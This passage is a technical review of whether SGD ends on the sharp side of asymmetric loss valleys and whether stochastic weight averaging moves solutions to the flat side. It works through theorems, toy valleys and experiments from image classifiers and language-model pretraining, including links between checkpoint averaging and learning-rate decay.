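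The shift may not be equally likely in both directions. Larger weights make a classifier more confident, which raises the loss on examples it gets wrong, and a trained network usually gets a larger share of test examples wrong than of training examples. So the population loss should often have its minimum at smaller weights than the training loss does, and smaller weights are on the sharp side. If the valley nearly always moves that way, the training minimum is a better choice than any point on the flat side. With c = 5, the flat side is still better if the valley moves towards it more than one time in six, but nobody seems to have measured how often it does.

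### Whether SGD seeks flatness

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether SGD tends to reach flat minima rather than sharp ones. Neither answer would settle where in a given valley it is best to stop, because the dispute is about which minimum training reaches.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, study deep linear networks that learn from noisy labels. They build on earlier results that SGD with a small learning rate η approximately minimises

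L + (η/4) × (average squared length of a batch gradient)

Among minima with equal training loss, SGD moves towards those where the batch gradients are smallest. At such a minimum, the remaining errors are the noise in the labels, so an output with noisy labels contributes more to the gradients than an output with clean ones. SGD therefore makes the noisy outputs less sensitive to the weights, even if the clean outputs become more sensitive. Sharpness, measured here by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, counts all outputs equally.

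SGD selects the flattest minimum only if the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs. With uneven noise, it selects a sharper minimum, with no upper limit on its sharpness. In experiments with small nonlinear networks, including a transformer, solutions also became sharper as the noise became more uneven. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the rise in sharpness. The theory covers only small learning rates, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that SGD could behave differently at large ones.

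Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, argue that SGD does tend towards flat minima if flatness is measured properly. They use the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change as the weights move. Their measure multiplies the Hessian by the inverse of this matrix and adds up the eigenvalues of the result. Rescaling the weights changes both matrices, but the changes cancel, so the measure stays the same. Under further assumptions about the noise in SGD, they derive that training is exponentially more likely to settle at minima where this measure is low. In their experiments with small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measure tracked generalisation better than ordinary sharpness did.

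In the networks that prompted the rescaling objection, rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue in that direction and no inverse. The theory behind the measure assumes that the inverse exists. In the experiments, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the matrix and add a small constant before dividing. They acknowledge that the diagonal version is only approximately unaffected by rescaling, and the added constant weakens that property further.

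## Does averaging weights move the solution to the flat side?

Averaging the weights from an SGD run should give a point on the flat side of an asymmetric valley, provided the batch noise is not much stronger on the sharp side. A theorem by He and colleagues reaches this conclusion under conditions that real networks are unlikely to meet, but a simpler argument about SGD's long-run behaviour also leads to it. In image classifiers, the averaged solution does lie away from the steep wall, measured along the line to a nearby SGD solution. The remaining tests add less evidence because they largely repeat that observation or their results have other explanations.

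### How stochastic weight averaging works

Averaging the points of an SGD run is an old technique in convex optimisation. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, adapted it to neural networks as SWA:

1. Train the network normally, usually for about 75% of the planned epochs.
2. Continue SGD with a learning rate that either stays constant and fairly high or moves in cycles. In each cycle the rate falls steadily and then jumps back up.
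3. Add the current weights w to a running average, once per epoch or at the lowest learning rate of each cycle. If the average already contains n points, the update is w_SWA → (n·w_SWA + w)/(n + 1).
4. After training, pass the data through the averaged network once more to recompute the means and standard deviations that batch normalisation stores.

Averaging does not affect the SGD run. It requires little more than the memory for a second copy of the weights and the final pass through the data. The high learning rate matters because it keeps the points spread out. When Izmailov and colleagues instead took an exponentially weighted average of the weights from ordinary SGD, the average performed about as well as SGD alone.

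Their main results were improvements in test accuracy of about one percentage point:

| Network | Dataset | SGD | SWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 72.55% | 73.91% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 78.49% | 79.77% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 80.82% | 81.46% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.15% | 76.97% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.31% | 78.94% |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 77.65% | 78.44% |

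On CIFAR-100, SWA and SGD trained for the same number of epochs. On ImageNet, SWA started from a fully trained network and ran for ten more epochs, and the SGD column is for that network before the extra training. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate. The individual points reached about 65% accuracy, but averaging their weights gave a network that reached 81.7%. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) describes later variants that average a rolling window of recent checkpoints or give recent points more weight.

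Izmailov and colleagues were also the first to report the asymmetry. They plotted the loss along the line from the SWA solution to the SGD solution and found that SGD had stopped at the edge of a wide flat region, next to a steep rise. SWA was near the centre of the region, where the training loss was often slightly higher. This fits the idea that averaging moves the solution to the flat side, because the centre of a lopsided valley is on the flat side of its lowest point. In the earlier valley with slopes of 0.2 and 1, the loss is below 0.2 between −0.2 and 1, and the centre of that region is 0.4 units up the flat side.

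### Why the weights stay longer on the flat side

The gradient is larger on the sharp side, so a single step can carry the weights off it, while the way back down the flat side takes many small steps. In the valley with slopes of 0.2 and 1, take a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise. A step on the flat side moves the weights by 0.02, and a step on the sharp side moves them by 0.1. Starting from 0.09, the weights go through

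0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, −0.01

and then return to 0.09. Five of the six points are on the flat side, and the average is 0.04.

He and colleagues argue that averaging still favours the flat side when the learning rate is too small for the weights to cross the bottom, because the weights approach the bottom more slowly from that side. With a learning rate of 0.001, a run takes 5,000 steps to reach the bottom from one unit up the flat side, and 1,000 from one unit up the sharp side. The average positions over 10,000 steps are about 0.25 and −0.05, so the expected average is 0.1 if both starting points are equally likely. This effect comes entirely from the approach, so it disappears if averaging starts after the weights reach the bottom.

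### The theorem and its conditions

He and colleagues prove a version of the first argument. They place the bottom of a one-dimensional valley at w = 0, with the flat side at positive w, and make four assumptions:

- The slope on the flat side is always between b and p, both positive.
- The slope on the sharp side is always between cp and some larger number B, where c is a "large constant".
- The noise in the gradient never exceeds ν, and ν is at most p.
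- (B + ν)/b is less than e^(c/3)/6.

The theorem divides the run into rounds, each of which starts when the weights cross from the sharp side to the flat side. It states that the expected average position in a round is at least a positive amount that depends on the learning rate, the slopes and the noise.

The fourth condition requires a large ratio c. B is at least cp and p is at least b, so (B + ν)/b is at least c. The condition can therefore hold only if c is less than e^(c/3)/6, which is true only for ratios above about 13. Five of the six random directions in the preprint have ratios between 2.3 and 12.1, so they fail. The sixth, for DenseNet-100 on CIFAR-10, has a ratio of 452.5. Along the lines between SWA and SGD solutions, the ratios are 25, 6 and 699, so two of the three are high enough.

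The conference version has the same condition, but its example direction for ResNet-110 has a ratio of 15. This ratio is enough if the steepest slope on the sharp side, plus the noise, is less than about 25 times the gentlest slope on the flat side.

A high ratio isn't necessary. Under the first three conditions, a step from the flat side can overshoot the bottom by at most 2ηp, where η is the learning rate. The next step moves the weights back by at least η(c − 1)p, so they land at least (c − 3)ηp up the flat side. These two positions sum to at least (c − 5)ηp, and every other point in the round is on the flat side. The average is therefore on the flat side in every round if c is at least 5. The proof by He and colleagues uses a similar bound, but only for the cases that their main estimate leaves out. With this simpler argument, only the ratio of 2.3 is too low.

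The other conditions are harder to relax. The slopes must stay above b and cp all the way to the bottom, so the valley needs a sharp corner there. All the published directions exclude a zone around the bottom. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the preprint's direction is asymmetric only beyond 1.2 units from the bottom. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a slope of 1.5, a plain gradient step moves the weights 0.15 units. Without strong noise or momentum, the weights would hardly reach the part of the valley where He and colleagues measured the asymmetry.

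However, the theorem requires that the noise not exceed the upper bound on the flat side's slope, which is only 0.00022 for the direction with the ratio of 452.5. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) cites this analysis as confirming that averaging favours the flat side, but the theorem confirms this only for an idealised valley with very little noise.

### What happens with strong noise

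Another argument works with noise of any size. Suppose that SGD runs at a constant learning rate η until it reaches a steady state, in which the weights keep moving but their distribution no longer changes. Each step is

w → w − η(slope at w + noise)

The average of w is the same before and after the step, and the noise averages to zero, so the average slope must also be zero. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) uses this fact to study SGD on smooth convex functions.

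In a valley with straight walls, the slope is p on the flat side and −cp on the sharp side. If the weights are on the flat side for a fraction f of the time, then

f·p = (1 − f)·cp

so f = c/(c + 1). With slopes of 0.2 and 1, the weights are on the flat side five-sixths of the time, whatever the learning rate or the strength of the noise. This is the same share as in the six-point cycle above.

The average position also depends on how far the weights move up each side. As a worked illustration, take a learning rate of 0.001 and noise with a standard deviation σ of 10, the same everywhere. The diffusion approximation treats the many small noisy steps as continuous random motion, and gives a long-run probability density proportional to

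exp(−2L(w)/(ησ²)) = exp(−20L(w))

The average distance from the bottom is then 0.25 on the flat side and 0.05 on the sharp side. Weighting these distances by the time on each side gives

⅚ · 0.25 − ⅙ · 0.05 = 0.2

So the average iterate is 0.2 units up the flat side. Without noise, the same learning rate would put it only about 0.0004 units up. The large effect therefore comes from noise, which the theorem rules out.

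This result depends on the noise being equally strong on both sides. If its standard deviation is 10 on the flat side but 50 on the sharp side, the weights still spend five-sixths of their time on the flat side, but their average distance up the sharp side grows to 1.25, so the two sides cancel and the average is zero. Even stronger noise on the sharp side would move the average to that side. This could matter in practice, because gradients from individual examples may well vary more where the loss is steep. He and colleagues did not measure the noise on each side.

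A randomly chosen point from the steady state has the same expected position as the average of the run, so averaging doesn't create the shift towards the flat side. Averaging keeps the shift and cancels much of the scatter, while lowering the learning rate towards zero removes both.

### Smooth valleys

For a smooth valley, let h be the curvature at the bottom and k the third derivative. The slope at a small distance w is about hw + ½kw². Its average must be zero, so the average position is approximately

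−k × variance/(2h)

where the variance measures the scatter of the weights around the bottom. This is on the flat side, whatever the sign of k.

For example, suppose we add t to both weights of the small network at a = b = 1. At the minimum, the second derivative of the loss with respect to t is 4 and the third is 12. If SGD scatters t with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the average of t is about −0.015. The shift towards the flat side is small compared with the scatter.

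The position that minimises the expected population loss under a random shift of size δ̄ from the training loss has the same formula, with δ̄² in place of the variance. Averaging therefore reaches the best position if the variance of SGD's iterates equals δ̄², but nothing in SGD guarantees this. To the same approximation, averaging does better than the training minimum if the variance is less than 2δ̄², and worse if it is greater.

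Dieuleveut and colleagues derive the same shift for many weights at once, assuming a strongly convex loss. Their printed formula omits a factor of −½, and without the minus sign it would put the average on the steep side. They also show that the average's distance from the minimum is proportional to the learning rate, while individual points scatter in proportion to the square root of the learning rate.

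This explains why some theories of SGD contain no such shift. Chen, Mou and Maguluri (2021), in *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms*, measure distances in units of the square root of the learning rate. In these units, the distribution of the weights around a smooth minimum approaches a bell curve centred on that minimum as the learning rate approaches zero. The shift remains at any fixed learning rate but vanishes in this limit. Izmailov and colleagues also assume a bell curve centred on the minimum in one of their explanations of SWA. Under that assumption, the average would converge to the training minimum.

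Dieuleveut and colleagues treat the shift as an error. They assume fresh examples at every step, so SGD minimises the population loss directly and any distance from the minimum increases that loss. To remove most of the error, they run SGD at two learning rates, one twice the other, and average the weights in each run. They then double the average from the run with the smaller rate and subtract the average from the run with the larger rate. The shift can be useful only if training reuses examples and the minimum of the training loss is away from the minimum of the population loss.

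In a network with many weights, the steepest directions contribute most clearly. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) studies full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability, where the weights swing back and forth along these directions. The average gradient over a swing is the gradient at the average point plus a term that pushes towards lower sharpness. In one dimension, setting this sum to zero gives the formula above. The paper's equations accurately predicted the averaged paths of several networks, but how to extend the method to SGD remains an open question in the paper.

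How much of this applies to real networks depends on how far their valleys depart from parabolas, because in a parabola the average coincides with the minimum. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) tested a quadratic approximation by pushing a trained network uphill and letting SGD bring it back. The approximation followed the true loss closely, and its error shrank as the weights returned. The average should therefore shift only slightly from that minimum. The shift could still be larger at higher learning rates, where the weights move further up the walls. For convex losses, *Convergence and concentration properties of constant step-size SGD through Markov chains* (2023) derives an upper limit on the shift that grows with both the noise and the learning rate.

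### SWA and SGD solutions in the same basin

He and colleagues tested the idea in image classifiers by running SWA and then continuing from the averaged weights using SGD with a small learning rate. The loss had no bump along the line between the two solutions, so they were in the same basin. The SWA solution was on the flat side, with a higher training loss and a lower test loss than the SGD solution.

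They report these accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Training, SWA | Training, SGD | Test, SWA | Test, SGD | Test gain from SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 94.98% | 97.52% | 78.94% | 78.29% | 0.65 points |
| ResNet-164 | 97.48% | 99.12% | 80.69% | 76.56% | 4.13 points |
| DenseNet-100 | 99.84% | 99.87% | 72.29% | 71.46% | 0.83 points |

In each case, SGD fitted the training images better but did worse on the test images. This is good evidence that the lowest training loss in a basin need not give the best test accuracy.

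The gain for ResNet-164 is far larger than the other two, mainly because the SGD solution did unusually badly. Izmailov and colleagues got 78.49% from ordinary SGD with a ResNet-164 on the same dataset, almost two points more than He and colleagues got, and SWA improved on that by 1.28 points. A reviewer of He and colleagues' paper asked whether they had tuned SGD's learning rate. The gains of 0.65 and 0.83 points are more typical, but He and colleagues give only one figure per network and no spread between runs. The conference version's table leaves out DenseNet-100.

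The same reviewer asked why SGD started from the SWA solution, and how often an ordinary SGD run would end in the same valley. Starting there makes it likely that both solutions share a basin, so the experiment can't measure how often ordinary runs would end there. It also gives SGD extra training at a low learning rate, which could lower the loss by moving the weights further along nearly flat directions, where the average lags behind. SWA's higher training loss is therefore not enough to show that averaging moved the solution up the flat side, and the shape of the curve is better evidence.

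Even the shape of the loss curve depends partly on how we choose the line. If two solutions have low loss and no bump between them, the loss must be fairly low everywhere between them. It can still rise steeply beyond either end, so the SGD solution could have a flat side facing SWA and a sharp side facing away even if averaging had no tendency towards flat sides. To check for this, we can also extend the line beyond the SWA solution. If the loss rises steeply there too, the curve looks the same from both ends.

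### An independent comparison

In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with SWA and with ordinary SGD, starting from the same initial weights. The two solutions were in the same basin. They then measured the loss along the line through both solutions, extending it past each one. The loss rose sharply beyond the SGD solution but changed slowly on both sides of the SWA solution. So the asymmetry at the SGD solution isn't only a result of drawing a line between two good networks. The comparison also avoids the problem of starting SGD from the averaged weights.

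They repeated the experiment with a graph network that summarises Python code, using Adam instead of SGD as the baseline. The baseline solution was again close to a steep rise, but the SWA solution was between the baseline and the point of lowest training loss on the line. The account by He and colleagues requires averaging to move the solution past the training minimum and up the other side. Here, averaging moved it away from the steep rise but not past the minimum. The test score was still close to its best at the SWA solution, and the points with lower training loss did worse on the test data.

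Kaddour and colleagues also tried averaging with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that computes each gradient at a nearby point with a higher loss. On CIFAR-100, the SAM solution was close to a steep side. After they averaged the points from the SAM run, the loss was about the same at equal distances on both sides of the averaged solution. This suggests that averaging moves solutions away from steep sides for more than one optimiser, though the evidence again covers only lines between trained solutions.

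### Adding random directions

He et al. wanted to show that averaging favours the flat side along many directions, not just the line between the SGD and SWA solutions. They added a random unit vector to the unit vector pointing from the SGD solution to the SWA solution, then plotted the loss along the resulting direction. They used ten random vectors for each network and dataset, and report that SWA was again on the flat side.

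These ten tests are far from independent. If the random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the original line and to each other, each combined direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with that line, and any two have a similarity of about 0.5. More importantly, the two solutions differ only along the original line, so adding a perpendicular vector to the direction doesn't separate them any further. The asymmetry may also come mostly from the original line, since Li and colleagues found that random directions with entries of both signs usually look symmetrical. The tests show that the pattern holds after a large change of direction, but not that averaging moves the solution toward the flat side in unrelated directions.

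### Averaging only some of the parameters

If asymmetric directions come mainly from batch normalisation, averaging its parameters alone should give much of the benefit of averaging all the weights. He et al. tested this with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Averaging only the batch-normalisation parameters, which are 1.41% of the total, gave higher test accuracy than averaging an equal number of randomly chosen other parameters, though averaging all the weights was better still.

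The comparison matches the number of parameters but not their influence. Each scale affects a whole channel, so cancelling the noise in the scales could help more than cancelling it in the other parameters, even in a symmetrical valley. The result shows that averaging the scales is unusually effective, but it doesn't establish that asymmetry is the reason.

In a second test, He and colleagues trained two eight-layer ResNets, one with batch normalisation and one without, and started averaging at epoch 126. They used shallow networks because deeper ones are hard to train without batch normalisation. Averaging raised test accuracy in both, so it can help without batch normalisation, at least in a small network. The gain was larger with batch normalisation, but this difference is harder to interpret because batch normalisation also changes how quickly a network trains and how noisy its gradients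 are.

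## Is asymmetry needed to explain why weight averaging works?

Weight averaging would help even in a symmetrical valley, because it cancels the noise that keeps SGD's weights scattered around the bottom. Lowering the learning rate has much the same effect, and in language-model pretraining the two methods often reach a similar loss. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on asymmetry. Asymmetry could still explain a smaller gain in some image classifiers, where averaged weights do better on new data than weights trained down to a low learning rate, despite a higher training loss.

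### Cancelling noise in a symmetrical valley

Take a valley with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. One step of SGD is

x → x − η(hx + ξ)

where η is the learning rate and ξ is the batch noise, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The slope pulls x towards the bottom, and the noise pushes it away again. After a while, the variance of x settles at

ησ²/(h(2 − ηh))

With h = 1, η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the variance is 0.053, and the loss averages 0.026 above the minimum. More steps at the same learning rate do not reduce either.

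Now average T successive positions. Adding up the T steps gives

x_T − x₀ = −ηT(h·x̄ + ξ̄)

where x̄ is the average position and ξ̄ is the average noise. The left-hand side stays small because the weights remain near the bottom. Over a long run, x̄ is therefore close to −ξ̄/h. If the noise is independent from step to step, the average position has a variance of about σ²/(h²T), and its excess loss is about σ²/(2hT). For T = 1,000 this is 0.0005, about 50 times lower than for a single point.

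This valley is symmetric, so asymmetry contributes nothing to the gain. The result also doesn't depend on the learning rate, so SGD can take larger steps without making a long average noisier. This is the classical case for Polyak–Ruppert averaging, which *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping) traces to work by David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990. For least-squares problems, averaging achieves the best possible rate of improvement. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a result showing that the last point of a run with a polynomially decaying learning rate can be worse by a factor of the condition number.

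The calculation assumes that x has already reached the bottom. In a flatter direction with h = 0.001, the same learning rate needs about 7,000 steps to halve x's distance from the bottom. An average over the last 1,000 steps is about 500 steps behind the latest point. A good averaging window is long enough to cancel noise but short enough to limit this lag.

### The link to learning-rate decay

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show that averaging checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, amounts to applying a learning-rate schedule after the fact. Start from weights θ₀ and let u₁ to u₄ be the optimiser's next four updates. The first checkpoint is θ₁ = θ₀ + u₁, the second is θ₂ = θ₀ + u₁ + u₂, and so on. All four checkpoints contain u₁, three contain u₂, two contain u₃ and one contains u₄. Their average is therefore

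¼(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄) = θ₀ + u₁ + ¾u₂ + ½u₃ + ¼u₄

Averaging checkpoints multiplies each recorded update by the total weight of the checkpoints that contain it. A uniform average therefore shrinks the updates just as a linearly falling learning rate would.

We can also calculate the checkpoint weights from a schedule by subtracting each update's weight from the one before it. If the learning rate falls as 1 − √s, where s is the completed fraction of the decay, the four updates have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.13. The checkpoints then have weights of 0.5, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13.

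The identity follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any optimiser and any valley shape. It is therefore not evidence that valleys are symmetric.

A run that actually lowers its learning rate still ends at a different point from the average, because its first shortened step leads to a different point and its later gradients then differ from the recorded ones. For example, on a noise-free parabola with ηh = 0.5, four full steps from x = 1 lead to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, which average 0.234. If the learning rate instead falls after the first step to ¾, ½ and then ¼ of its initial value, the run ends at 0.205.

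Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, derive checkpoint weights that remove this difference for quadratic losses. A full step multiplies x by t = 1 − ηh, so checkpoint i is at tⁱ. A step at a fraction W of the full learning rate multiplies x by 1 − W + Wt. The product of the four factors is a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the checkpoint weights. In this example they are about 0.09, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.09, and the weighted average is exactly where the decay run ends. The match holds for full gradients, but batch noise would break it because noise from a given step affects the average and the decay run differently.

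For losses that are not quadratic, Wang and colleagues prove that the checkpoints do not contain enough information to determine where a decaying learning rate would lead. They construct pairs of smooth convex losses on which ordinary gradient descent visits the same points, with the same gradients and loss values, but a decaying learning rate leads to different end points.

They also tested their quadratic averaging weights on published checkpoints of two language models, with 3 billion and 9 billion parameters, and compared them with the weights from the simpler identity on groups of benchmarks. The results were mixed over the shortest windows, of about 0.4 trillion tokens. Over the longest, of 1.4 to 1.6 trillion tokens, the quadratic weights scored higher in 29 of 36 comparisons. So a symmetrical model is useful for choosing an average over a long window, although benchmark scores do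 not show how close the average came to the end of a real decay run.

### Bouncing between the walls of a river valley

The river-valley model applies the same idea to a run that is still making progress. Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, define the river as a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest direction, the Hessian eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Every other direction curves up steeply. Their simplest example is

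½hx² − y

with x across the valley and y along the river, as before.

Each gradient step increases y by η, so a larger learning rate moves the weights along the valley faster. It can also make x bounce between the walls, and batch noise adds to the scatter. The loss then stays high even though the weights have moved far along the valley. Lowering the learning rate lets the weights settle on the valley floor, and the loss drops sharply. Averaging the weights produces a similar drop because displacements toward opposite walls cancel.

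We can combine this with the noise calculation above, keeping h = 1, η = 0.1 and σ = 1 but giving the river a slope of 0.01, so that each step lowers the floor by 0.00001. A single point is on average 0.026 above the floor. An average over the last 100 steps is about 0.005 above the floor at the latest position, mostly because of leftover noise. An average over 1,000 steps is about as high, mostly because of lag. The best window is about 300 steps, which reduces the excess to 0.003.

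Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, tested this picture on a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 6 billion tokens. They saved checkpoints from a run with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) at a constant learning rate. From each checkpoint, they trained briefly while decaying the learning rate from only 0.0001. Such small steps make little progress along a river, but the loss still dropped sharply, as we would expect if the weights had been bouncing between walls.

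The same decay phase had almost no effect on checkpoints from a schedule-free version of AdamW. Schedule-free methods keep an average of the weights and use it during training:

- z is the point that the optimiser updates.
- x is the running average of the z values, and the final model.
- y = (1 − β)z + βx is where the optimiser computes the gradient, often with β around 0.9.

Further averaging did not improve the well-tuned schedule-free run either, which suggests that x was already close to the valley floor. With β set to 0.1 or 0.5, the decay phase lowered the loss again, so the method depends on computing gradients close enough to the average.

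None of this requires lopsided walls, but it does not rule them out. To illustrate a river valley, Song, Baek and colleagues use the loss

½(ab − 1)² + log(1 + e^(−a))

which is the loss of the small network from earlier sections plus a term that makes the curve ab = 1 slope gently downhill as a grows. The small network's valley is asymmetric at a = b = 1, so a river can run between unequal walls.

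### Can averaging replace decay in practice?

*Training for the Model You Return* (2026) reports that virtually all modern open-source language models were trained using some form of weight averaging. If averaging mainly cancels noise, it should be able to replace learning-rate decay, and combining the two should add little beyond what either achieves alone.

*Anytime Pretraining* is the most direct test of averaging as a replacement for learning-rate decay. Meterez, Nair and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 300 million weights at a constant learning rate and averaged the weights with a half-life of about 4% of the steps taken so far. They compared each run with a series of cosine-decay runs, each tuned for its own length. The standard training length, called 1× Chinchilla, is about 20 tokens per weight.

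The constant-rate settings were chosen at 4× Chinchilla and kept for longer runs. Up to 32× Chinchilla, the smaller model's loss was never more than 0.0051 above that of the best cosine run. The larger model did better than cosine at every length tested from 4× to 16×.

They then raised the batch size for the smaller model from 256 to 4,096 sequences. Larger batches make gradients less noisy, so a quadratic model predicts less need for decay and more benefit from a high learning rate. As predicted, the constant rate with averaging generally beat cosine at every length beyond 1×.

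Tian and colleagues report similar results at a much larger scale. Their model uses 1.4 billion of its 16.3 billion weights for each token. At several points in a 10-trillion-token run, an average of four checkpoints performed about as well as a separate run that decayed the learning rate over 100 billion tokens. Averaging checkpoints from a decay phase gave no further gain, and neither did starting a decay phase from an averaged model. They conclude that averaging and decay are alternative ways to reach a similar goal.

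The broader comparison by Ajroldi and colleagues is less favourable to replacing learning-rate decay with averaging. They tested averaging on seven tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. With averaging, training reached a target score in 78% of the usual steps on average, and the estimated computing time for all seven tasks fell by about 15%. An averaging window of about 1% of the training run worked well across tasks. But when the learning rate decayed to zero, the averaged and ordinary weights performed almost equally well by the end of training. Averaging without decay gave worse results than decay on every task except medical image reconstruction, where results varied a lot between runs.

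The studies used different tasks and averaging methods, which may explain why their results conflict, rather than any disagreement over the principle. For instance, a fixed window can become too short as training continues, while the window in *Anytime Pretraining* kept growing. In a different setting, the schedule-free method in *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) clearly beat decay, but only in a very long run. At 1,000 tokens per weight, a model with 500 million weights needed 31% less training to reach the same loss. At 20 to 100 tokens per weight, the final loss was no better.

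### Averaging changes the best final learning rate

If averaging removes noise, a run that ends with averaging should be able to keep a higher learning rate. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, show this for a single noisy step on ½hx². Suppose the step takes x₀ to x₀ − ηg, where g is the noisy gradient, and we return a mixture of the last point and the average of the two points:

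(1 − α)·(last point) + α·(average) = x₀ − (1 − α/2)ηg

The mixture is the same as a step with a learning rate of (1 − α/2)η. If the best learning rate without averaging is η*, the best one with averaging is therefore η*/(1 − α/2), which is 2η* for full averaging (α = 1).

They tested the prediction on a language model with 286 million weights. They stopped the learning rate from falling below 5%, 10% or 15% of its peak, and measured bits per byte on held-out text, where lower is better. The averaged model was a mixture with α = 0.55, using the last eight checkpoints, which covered about 7.5% of the run. The table gives the change from the 5% runs, averaged over five data orders.

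| Lowest learning rate | Last point | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of peak | +0.0009 | −0.0005 |
| 15% of peak | +0.0038 | −0.0008 |

The higher learning rate made the last point worse but the averaged model better. The improvement exceeded the uncertainty at 15% but not at 10%. The higher rate also favoured averaging when AdamW alone replaced the original mixture of two optimisers.

The amount of averaging mattered too. In the 5% runs, α = 0.4 lowered bits per byte by 0.0008, but full averaging raised it by 0.0007. This fits the trade-off between noise and lag, since a full average of the last eight checkpoints puts more weight on old positions. All these effects are small, around a tenth of a percent in a larger model that scored about 0.72.

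A valley with unequal walls would probably also favour a higher final learning rate when we average, because averaging removes scatter there too. So the experiment shows that a symmetrical model is sufficient, but not that real valleys are symmetrical.

### How well a symmetrical model predicts training

Meterez and colleagues tested the quadratic approximation on their 150-million-weight language model. At each tenth of the training run, they replaced the loss with a quadratic built from the Gauss–Newton term, trained on it for up to another 10% of the run, and then measured the true loss at the averaged weights. They counted the approximation as accurate if the fall in loss was within 10% of the fall in the original run.

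From a checkpoint 90% of the way through training, the quadratic stayed accurate for 8.4% to 10% of the full run, depending on the batch size. From the halfway point or earlier, it stayed accurate for at most 1.9%. A symmetrical valley is therefore a good model for the last part of training, when people usually average weights.

The quadratic explanation is incomplete. Meterez and colleagues also tested a version that made the network's output linear in the weights but kept the original cross-entropy loss. Starting 70% of the way through training, this version stayed accurate for 3.5% to 7.7% of the run, compared with 1% to 4.8% for the quadratic. Cross-entropy can give a linear model unequal walls, as it did in the softmax classifier of Li and colleagues, but it also departs from a parabola in symmetrical ways, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. A small displacement towards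 a flat side could also go undetected within the 10% error allowance.

### What would tell the explanations apart

A run whose learning rate has fallen to zero is a better baseline for testing the role of asymmetry than a single point from a run at a high learning rate. The weight average should beat the single point in both symmetrical and asymmetric smooth valleys. The average and the decayed run both reach the bottom of a symmetrical valley, but in an asymmetric one the average stays displaced towards the flat side.

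The table below gives the predictions for a long average at a constant learning rate, assuming the noise is equally strong on both sides and neither run is still moving along a river.

| Measurement | Symmetrical valley | Asymmetric valley |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss, compared with the decayed run | Equal | Higher |
| Position if the learning rate doubles | Unchanged | Further up the flat side |
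| Loss on new data, if training never repeats examples | Equal | Higher |
| Loss on new data, if training repeats examples | Equal | Can be lower if the population loss has shifted |

Lag can also raise the training loss of an average, so the loss alone is not enough to distinguish lag from asymmetry. But lag grows with the length of the averaging window, while the displacement caused by asymmetry levels off. Varying the window and the learning rate separately would help to tell the two apart.

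The sizes of the effects depend strongly on the shape of the valley. In the small network with output ab, scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the diagonal adds about 0.02 to the loss. A long average removes nearly all of this but stays slightly up the flat side, which raises the training loss by about 0.00045. If the population loss has shifted by 0.1 in an unknown direction, this displacement instead lowers the expected population loss by about 0.00045. In that case, cancelling the noise reduces the loss more than 40 times as much as the asymmetry does.

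The result is very different in the valley with straight slopes of 0.2 and 1, where the average in the previous section's noisy run was 0.2 units up the flat side, at a training loss of 0.04. Single points had an average training loss of 0.05, so averaging removed only a fifth of the excess. If the population loss is shifted by one unit in an unknown direction, its expected value is about 0.52 for both a single point and the average, compared with 0.6 at the training minimum. Almost all of this improvement comes from the high learning rate, and hardly any from averaging.

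Real classifiers look more like the smooth example in this respect. In the constant-learning-rate experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, averaging raised test accuracy by nearly 17 points, to 0.9 points above ordinary SGD with learning-rate decay. Noise cancellation can account for most of that rise. Asymmetry is a possible explanation only for the last 0.9 points, and the two runs' different training schedules may also have contributed to that difference.

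He and colleagues found that averaged weights had better test accuracy than SGD's despite a higher training loss. This is harder to explain by noise cancellation alone, although the extra training in their SGD run could have overfitted the training images even in a symmetrical valley. In Kaddour and colleagues' image classifier, the steep rise beyond the SGD solution fits asymmetry better. Their results for a code-summarising network fit noise cancellation at least as well as asymmetry.

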